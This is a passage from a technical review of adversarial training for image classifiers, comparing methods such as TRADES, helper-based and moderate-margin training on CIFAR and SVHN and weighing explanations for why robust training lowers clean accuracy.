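Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities, KL measures how much two such lists differ, and β and γ are weights. The first two terms are the TRADES loss. Each training step works as follows:

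1. Find the perturbation δ within the radius that changes the probabilities most.
2. Label x + δ with a standard network trained beforehand, and call the result ỹ.
3. Double the perturbation to create the helper example x + 2δ, and give it the label ỹ.
4. Update the weights to reduce the sum of the three terms.

For example, let x be an image of a cat and δ a perturbation of the full size, 8/255. If the standard network labels x + δ "dog", the second term pushes the network towards "cat" out to 8/255, while the third pushes it towards "dog" at 16/255. The boundary should fall between 8/255 and 16/255. A person would usually still see a cat at 16/255, so the helper's label is wrong.

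The method limits the margin only when the standard network mislabels x + δ. If that network still labels x + δ "cat", the helper example has the correct label, and the third term pushes the boundary beyond 16/255.

### How much accuracy helper-based training recovers

TRADES is based on a way of splitting robust error that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

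The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within the attack radius of a boundary. The equation holds by definition, so it can't explain why clean accuracy falls, but it is useful for comparing training methods.

In *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks with several methods under the same recipe and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. The results are averages over three runs. The boundary error in the table is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

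| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-10 boundary error | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.11% | 0% | 95.11% | 76.49% | 0% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 84.96% | 47.17% | 37.79% | 56.41% | 22.49% |
| TRADES | 84.09% | 50.26% | 33.83% | 57.23% | 23.83% |
| Helper-based | 85.45% | 49.68% | 35.77% | 58.39% | 23.78% |
| Standard teacher, no hard labels | 86.33% | 50.56% | 35.77% | 62.25% | 24.20% |

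On CIFAR-10, helper-based training gives 1.4 points higher accuracy on clean images than TRADES and 0.5 points higher than ordinary adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is still almost ten points below the standard network's. If excess margin explains the remaining gap, helper-based training removes little of that excess.

Part of the gain over TRADES may come from using a smaller β, which gives more weight to clean accuracy with or without helper examples. Al-Najjar and colleagues followed the original papers' recommendations and used β = 5 for TRADES but β = 2.5 for helper-based training. A TRADES network with β = 2.5 would be a better control.

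The standard network that labels the helper examples is another possible source of the gain. The last row of the table is Al-Najjar and colleagues' own method, which also uses a standard network as a teacher but does nothing explicit to limit the margin. Its loss is

β [ MSE(z(x), v(x)) + MSE(z(x′), v(x)) ] + MSE(z(x), z(x′))

where x′ is the adversarial example, z gives the logits of the network in training, v gives the teacher's logits, and MSE is the mean squared difference. The second term pulls the logits for the attacked image towards the teacher's logits for the clean one. This should keep the boundary away from the image, yet clean accuracy is higher than with helper-based training on both datasets.

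Much of the benefit may therefore come from what the standard network has learned about clean images. Al-Najjar and colleagues argue that ordinary labels train a network to be fully confident even when classes resemble each other, whereas a teacher's output can reflect the resemblance. Their experiment doesn't rule out a geometric effect, because less confident targets may also produce smaller margins, and they did not measure boundary distance.

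Their results also show that clean and robust accuracy can rise together. On CIFAR-100, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 in their method increased clean accuracy from 52.88% to 62.25% and robust accuracy from 22.39% to 24.20%. On CIFAR-10, however, there was a trade-off beyond some point. The highest β they tried, 0.4, gave 87.71% clean accuracy and 48.97% robust accuracy.

### Giving each image its own radius

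Liang and colleagues attribute excess margin partly to using one radius for every image. If an image lies 2/255 from the boundary, training at 8/255 is meant to move the boundary another 6/255 into the neighbouring class's region. They trained networks at several radii and found that each increase in radius raised robust accuracy by less than the one before, while clean accuracy kept falling.

Their method, moderate-margin adversarial training, sets each image's perturbation radius from its distance to the boundary of a network already trained at 8/255, as estimated with DeepFool. Misclassified images get a radius of zero. Among the rest, the nearest 40% get a radius equal to the largest distance in their group, the next 30% get their group's average distance, and the farthest 30% get their group's smallest distance.

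To save computation, Liang and colleagues replaced the distances with each image's largest logit and used radii of 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255 for the three groups. They also changed the loss and added a term that pulls the logits for clean images towards those of a teacher adversarially trained at 6/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | SVHN clean | SVHN robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
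| Ordinary adversarial | 83.50% | 47.67% | 92.47% | 50.12% |
| TRADES | 81.57% | 48.33% | 91.25% | 53.44% |
| Helper-based | 85.95% | 47.28% | 92.88% | 51.06% |
| Moderate-margin | 85.32% | 48.49% | 93.45% | 52.13% |

The robust accuracies are again for AutoAttack at 8/255. Moderate-margin training beats ordinary adversarial training on all four measures. Helper-based training gains 2.5 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 here, five times as much as in Al-Najjar and colleagues' experiments, so the size of its benefit depends heavily on the training recipe. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli say their method gains clean accuracy without losing robustness, but it is slightly less robust than TRADES in every comparison in both tables.

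The radius used for the nearest group had little effect. Raising it from 3/255 to 7/255 lowered clean accuracy from 85.15% to 84.77% and raised accuracy under PGD from 55.16% to 55.69%. Putting more images into that group had a much larger effect. When Liang and colleagues did this by raising the group's upper limit on the largest logit from 2 to 4, clean accuracy rose by 2.4 points and accuracy under PGD fell by 3.5 points.

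Their distance measurements fit less well with the idea that excess margin causes the loss of clean accuracy. Among 10,000 training images, the moderate-margin network had fewer close to the boundary than the ordinary adversarially trained network and more far from it. Its boundary was thus typically farther away, yet its clean accuracy was 1.8 points higher. TRADES had the fewest images close to the boundary and lower clean accuracy than either of the other two networks. Typical distance therefore doesn't determine clean accuracy, although the margin in particular directions still might.

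In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) isolated the images near the boundary more directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and selected the correctly classified training images that an attack within 0.8/255 could make the network misclassify. Reducing the perturbations for these images to 0.8/255, or to zero, left robust accuracy almost unchanged, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. The same reductions for the remaining images severely lowered robustness.

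This is good evidence that training on some images at the full radius lowers accuracy without improving robustness. It fits the two-dimensional example in which the discs around neighbouring images overlap, so no boundary can separate them. It also fits Wang and colleagues' own explanation that the perturbations of these images contain no pattern that helps with new images and act as noise.

*Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (Ge, 2023) describes GAIRAT, a method that weights each image's loss by its approximate distance from the boundary, with more weight for closer images. A method called MMA does the opposite and reduces the perturbations of images near the boundary. Wang and colleagues list CIFAR-10 results for both methods with a PreActResNet-18. Robust accuracy is almost the same, at 37.7% for GAIRAT and 37.2% for MMA, but clean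 accuracy is 78.7% for GAIRAT and 85.5% for MMA. The figures come from earlier papers with different training recipes, but the direction of the difference supports the idea that the changed geometry lowers clean accuracy.

Wang and colleagues added smaller perturbations near the boundary and a new penalty to ReBAT, a strong existing method. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. On CIFAR-100, they rose by 0.8 and 0.5 points. Recent work of this kind improves both accuracies slightly but leaves most of the clean-accuracy gap to standard networks.

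### Accurate features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2018. A standard network may gain accuracy from many patterns that each weakly predict the class on clean images but that an attacker can easily reverse. A robust network cannot rely on these patterns, so it loses the accuracy they provide.

Their artificial dataset has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. For example, p could be 0.95, d could be 3,600 and η could be 0.05.

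A single weak feature barely helps predict the class, but the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.05y and a standard deviation of 1/60. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the class 99.87% of the time. An l-infinity attack of size 0.1 can shift every weak feature against the class, which changes the mean to −0.05y and lowers accuracy to 0.13%. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature.

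| Quantity | Classifier using the weak features | Classifier using the strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.87% | 95% |
| Accuracy under attack at 0.1 | 0.13% | 95% |
| Typical l-infinity boundary distance | 0.05 | 1 |
| Boundary curvature | 0 | 0 |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the conflict. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − a, accuracy under this attack is at most ap/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution.

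Both classifiers in the table are linear, so neither boundary curvature nor the linearity of the scores changes. The boundary rotates 90 degrees, which changes the distance and the clean accuracy. The newly misclassified images have a misleading strong feature. They were no closer to the old boundary than the other images, because errors in the strong feature are independent of the weak features. A boundary that moved slightly too far outward would instead misclassify the images closest to it first.

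*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* provides some experimental support for this account in real networks. It concludes from experiments on image classifiers that the networks rely for their accuracy on the directions in which they are most vulnerable. But this finding concerns standard networks, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a robust network could recover by making better use of the remaining features.

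### Too few training images

In 2020, Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues argued that clean accuracy can fall even when a perfect robust classifier exists, because there are too few training images to find it. Their analysis covers linear regression and includes a small example of how adding a correctly labelled point can make predictions worse.

Suppose the true answer is y = x₁, and x₂ is irrelevant. In the test data, x₁ has a variance of 0.01 and x₂ has a variance of 1. Training picks the smallest weights that fit the data. With no informative examples, both weights are zero and the average squared error is 0.01.

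Adding the example (1, 1) with its correct answer, 1, raises the error. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5, so the error becomes 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.25. Adding a second example, (1, 0) with the answer 1, gives the correct weights and reduces the error to zero. Adversarial examples can have the same effect as the first added point, because their labels are correct but they change the fit in directions that matter for clean images.

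As a remedy, Raghunathan and colleagues label extra images with a standard network and include them in adversarial training. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for two classes of normally distributed images, where each image has d colour values. The gap between the lower bounds on clean and robust error grows as √d / log d, and about √d extra unlabelled images are enough to close it, up to a constant factor.

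The theorem requires new images that are independent of the training set. Wang and colleagues instead use altered copies of the training images, to avoid giving their method more data than the methods they compare it with. These copies aren't independent of the training set, so the theorem doesn't apply to their experiments.

Synthetic images give a partial test of the sample-size explanation. In the two series of CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, the PreActResNet-18 had 3.8 points higher clean accuracy with 100 million synthetic images than with 1 million, but each of the two larger networks had only 0.2 points higher. A shortage of images may account for part of the loss, but these results do not suggest that more images alone would remove it. The two series also come from different papers, so differences in training recipe may have contributed to these changes.

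### How far apart the classes are

If images of different classes are far enough apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Suppose images with different labels are always at least r apart, and a classifier gives each point the label of its nearest image. If one of these images is perturbed by less than r/2, the nearest image still has the original label, so the prediction cannot change.

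Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured these separations in 2020 and found that they were more than twice the usual attack radius in CIFAR-10 and several other datasets. They concluded that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on these datasets. They attributed the loss of clean accuracy to training methods that either fail to make networks smooth enough around the images or generalise poorly to new images.

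This shows that a suitable classifier exists for the images in the sample, but it doesn't refute the explanation based on fragile features. Consider a sample of 50,000 examples from the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues. Each example has 3,600 noisy features, so even the closest pair from different classes will typically differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, compared with an attack radius of 0.1. The sample looks well separated, although no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new examples.

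Clean accuracy and stability under attack necessarily conflict if perturbations within the attack radius can change the true class. For example, if two classes alternate in stripes as wide as the attack radius, a classifier that labels every clean image correctly has a boundary within that radius of every image. A classifier that gives every image the same label is completely stable, but it mislabels half of them.

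Attacks are normally supposed to leave the true class unchanged. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* calls such attacks "content-preserving" and "consistent". Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that small changes can break this assumption. They altered images slightly so that people saw a different class. Networks trained to ignore such changes kept their original answers, which were now wrong, so training for too much stability can cause errors.

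This problem should be most serious at large radii. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness Beyond Perceptual Limits* (Addepalli, 2021) addresses it by aligning the network's predictions during adversarial training with those of an "Oracle", an ideal labeller. The method outperformed existing ones at a radius of 16/255, and outperformed TRADES and PGD training at 8/255. The improvement at 8/255 doesn't show that labels change at that radius, since the method may help for other reasons.

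Label changes are unlikely to explain most of the loss at the usual CIFAR-10 radius, because perturbations of 8/255 rarely alter what a person sees. Label changes should also cause almost no loss at very small radii, yet the CIFAR-100 network that Srinivas and colleagues trained at an l2 radius of 0.1 lost about half a point of clean accuracy. That loss is small, but perturbations of that size are far too weak to change the class.

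The loss of accuracy may also depend on the direction of the perturbation. In 2024, Kasimir Tanner and colleagues analysed adversarial training for linear classifiers on data whose features differ in usefulness and robustness. They found that training can protect against perturbations in some directions without any loss of accuracy, but that protecting against others lowers it. This agrees with earlier evidence from Srinivas and colleagues that networks can lose off-manifold sensitivity without a steep drop in accuracy.

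*A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* approaches the same question by inserting pixels with a constant value into every image, which adds input directions that contain no information. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63% but lowered robustness to iterative attacks. Since the inserted pixels are the same in every clean image, how the network responds to changes in them can't affect clean accuracy. In principle, a network could therefore become robust to changes in these pixels without losing clean accuracy.

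Al-Najjar and colleagues reached 95.11% with a standard ResNet-18 and no extra pixels, so part of the accuracy gain from inserting pixels may reflect a weak baseline.

### What the exceptions rule out

In the MNIST networks of Paiton and colleagues, the decision boundary moved much farther from the data with almost no loss of clean accuracy, so a more distant boundary is not sufficient to lower accuracy. The result doesn't help to choose among the other explanations, because they are all compatible with a very small loss on MNIST. The digits are easy to learn, their classes are far apart, and the strokes alone may provide enough robust information.

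Low-curvature networks can test whether reducing the curvature of the loss function lowers clean accuracy. The networks of Srinivas and colleagues lost only 0.26 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, so reducing curvature in this way evidently does little harm. But adversarial training lowered accuracy only slightly more in the same experiment, which left little of a drop to explain, and nobody measured the curvature of the decision boundary. A penalty that made the boundary flat at the scale of 8/255 might lower accuracy more.

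Linearity itself also seems unlikely to cause the loss of clean accuracy. In Qin and colleagues' matched comparison, penalties on nonlinearity and steep gradients gave higher clean accuracy than adversarial training. Wang and colleagues use a similar penalty. They attack two altered copies of an image, blend the attacked copies, and train the network's output for the blend to match the same blend of its outputs for the copies before the attack.

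A linear function would give consistent outputs for the blend and its parts, and Wang and colleagues showed mathematically that the penalty depends on second and higher derivatives but not on the first. They combined the penalty with smaller perturbations near the boundary. Clean accuracy was higher than with ordinary adversarial training in five of six combinations of dataset and architecture, and 0.06 points lower in the sixth.

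Edge-aligned training shows that increased robustness doesn't fully explain the drop in clean accuracy. On ImageNet, it reduced clean accuracy slightly more than adversarial training did but produced much less robustness. If the drop depended only on how far the boundary moved, it should have been smaller in the edge-aligned network. The extra training objective may use capacity that the network needs for classification, and adversarial training could have the same effect.

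*TART* (2024) cites evidence that even very large networks run short of capacity during adversarial training because it smooths them excessively. Network size seems to matter. In the series with 1 million synthetic images, the largest network had about five points more clean accuracy than the smallest. By contrast, the standard ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had almost the same clean accuracy. This supports the possibility that robust classification needs a boundary that smaller networks cannot learn.

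### Following the images that adversarial training loses

A more decisive test would follow individual test images. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of one standard network for the same number of epochs, one on adversarial examples and one on clean images. The lost images are those that the original network and the clean copy classify correctly but the adversarial copy misclassifies.

The clean copy is an essential control because images close to a boundary often change label after any further training. Finding that the lost images were already close to the boundary would therefore prove little by itself. They should have been closer to the old boundary than the images that change label in the clean copy. Researchers should also compare images within the same class, because the loss differs between classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Al-Najjar and colleagues, the standard deviation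 of clean accuracy between classes was 9.4 points for ordinary adversarial training and 6.9 for their own method.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers would record the distance to the nearest boundary, the direction of that boundary and the class on the other side for every test image. During fine-tuning, they could use the speed formula of Xu and colleagues to detect when the boundary approaches each image, and they would check the result by measuring the distance directly at regular intervals. On CIFAR-10, a drop in clean accuracy like that of the ResNet-50 pair would yield at least 442 newly misclassified images, enough to estimate a share near 50% with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points.

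The second stage would vary the number of training images and the size of the network while keeping the geometry fixed. For each combination, researchers would adjust the training radius and a curvature penalty until the median boundary distance and boundary curvature matched chosen values. They would then compare clean accuracy with that of a standard network of the same size trained on the same images. The explanations lead to different expectations:

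| Explanation | Where the lost images were | More images, same geometry | Larger network, same geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess margin | Close to the old boundary, with the new label's class across it | Loss remains | Loss remains |
| Boundary too flat | Where the old boundary bent sharply | Loss remains | Loss remains |
| Limited capacity | No clear expectation | Little change | Loss shrinks |
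| Fragile features | Not unusually close to the old boundary | Loss remains | Loss remains |
| Too few images | No clear expectation | Loss shrinks | Little change |
| Label changes | Near images of another class | Loss remains | Loss remains |

These expectations are simplified, and several causes could operate together. Matching two medians also doesn't control the rest of the geometry, including the margin in particular directions. Repeating the first stage with helper-based training would test that margin separately. If excess margin caused the errors, most of the images that helper-based training recovers should have been close to the old boundary, and the training images on the other side should now have smaller margins in the direction of the recovered images. Comparison with a TRADES network trained with the same β, and with another that uses the same standard teacher but no helper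 examples, would show whether the recovery has a different cause.
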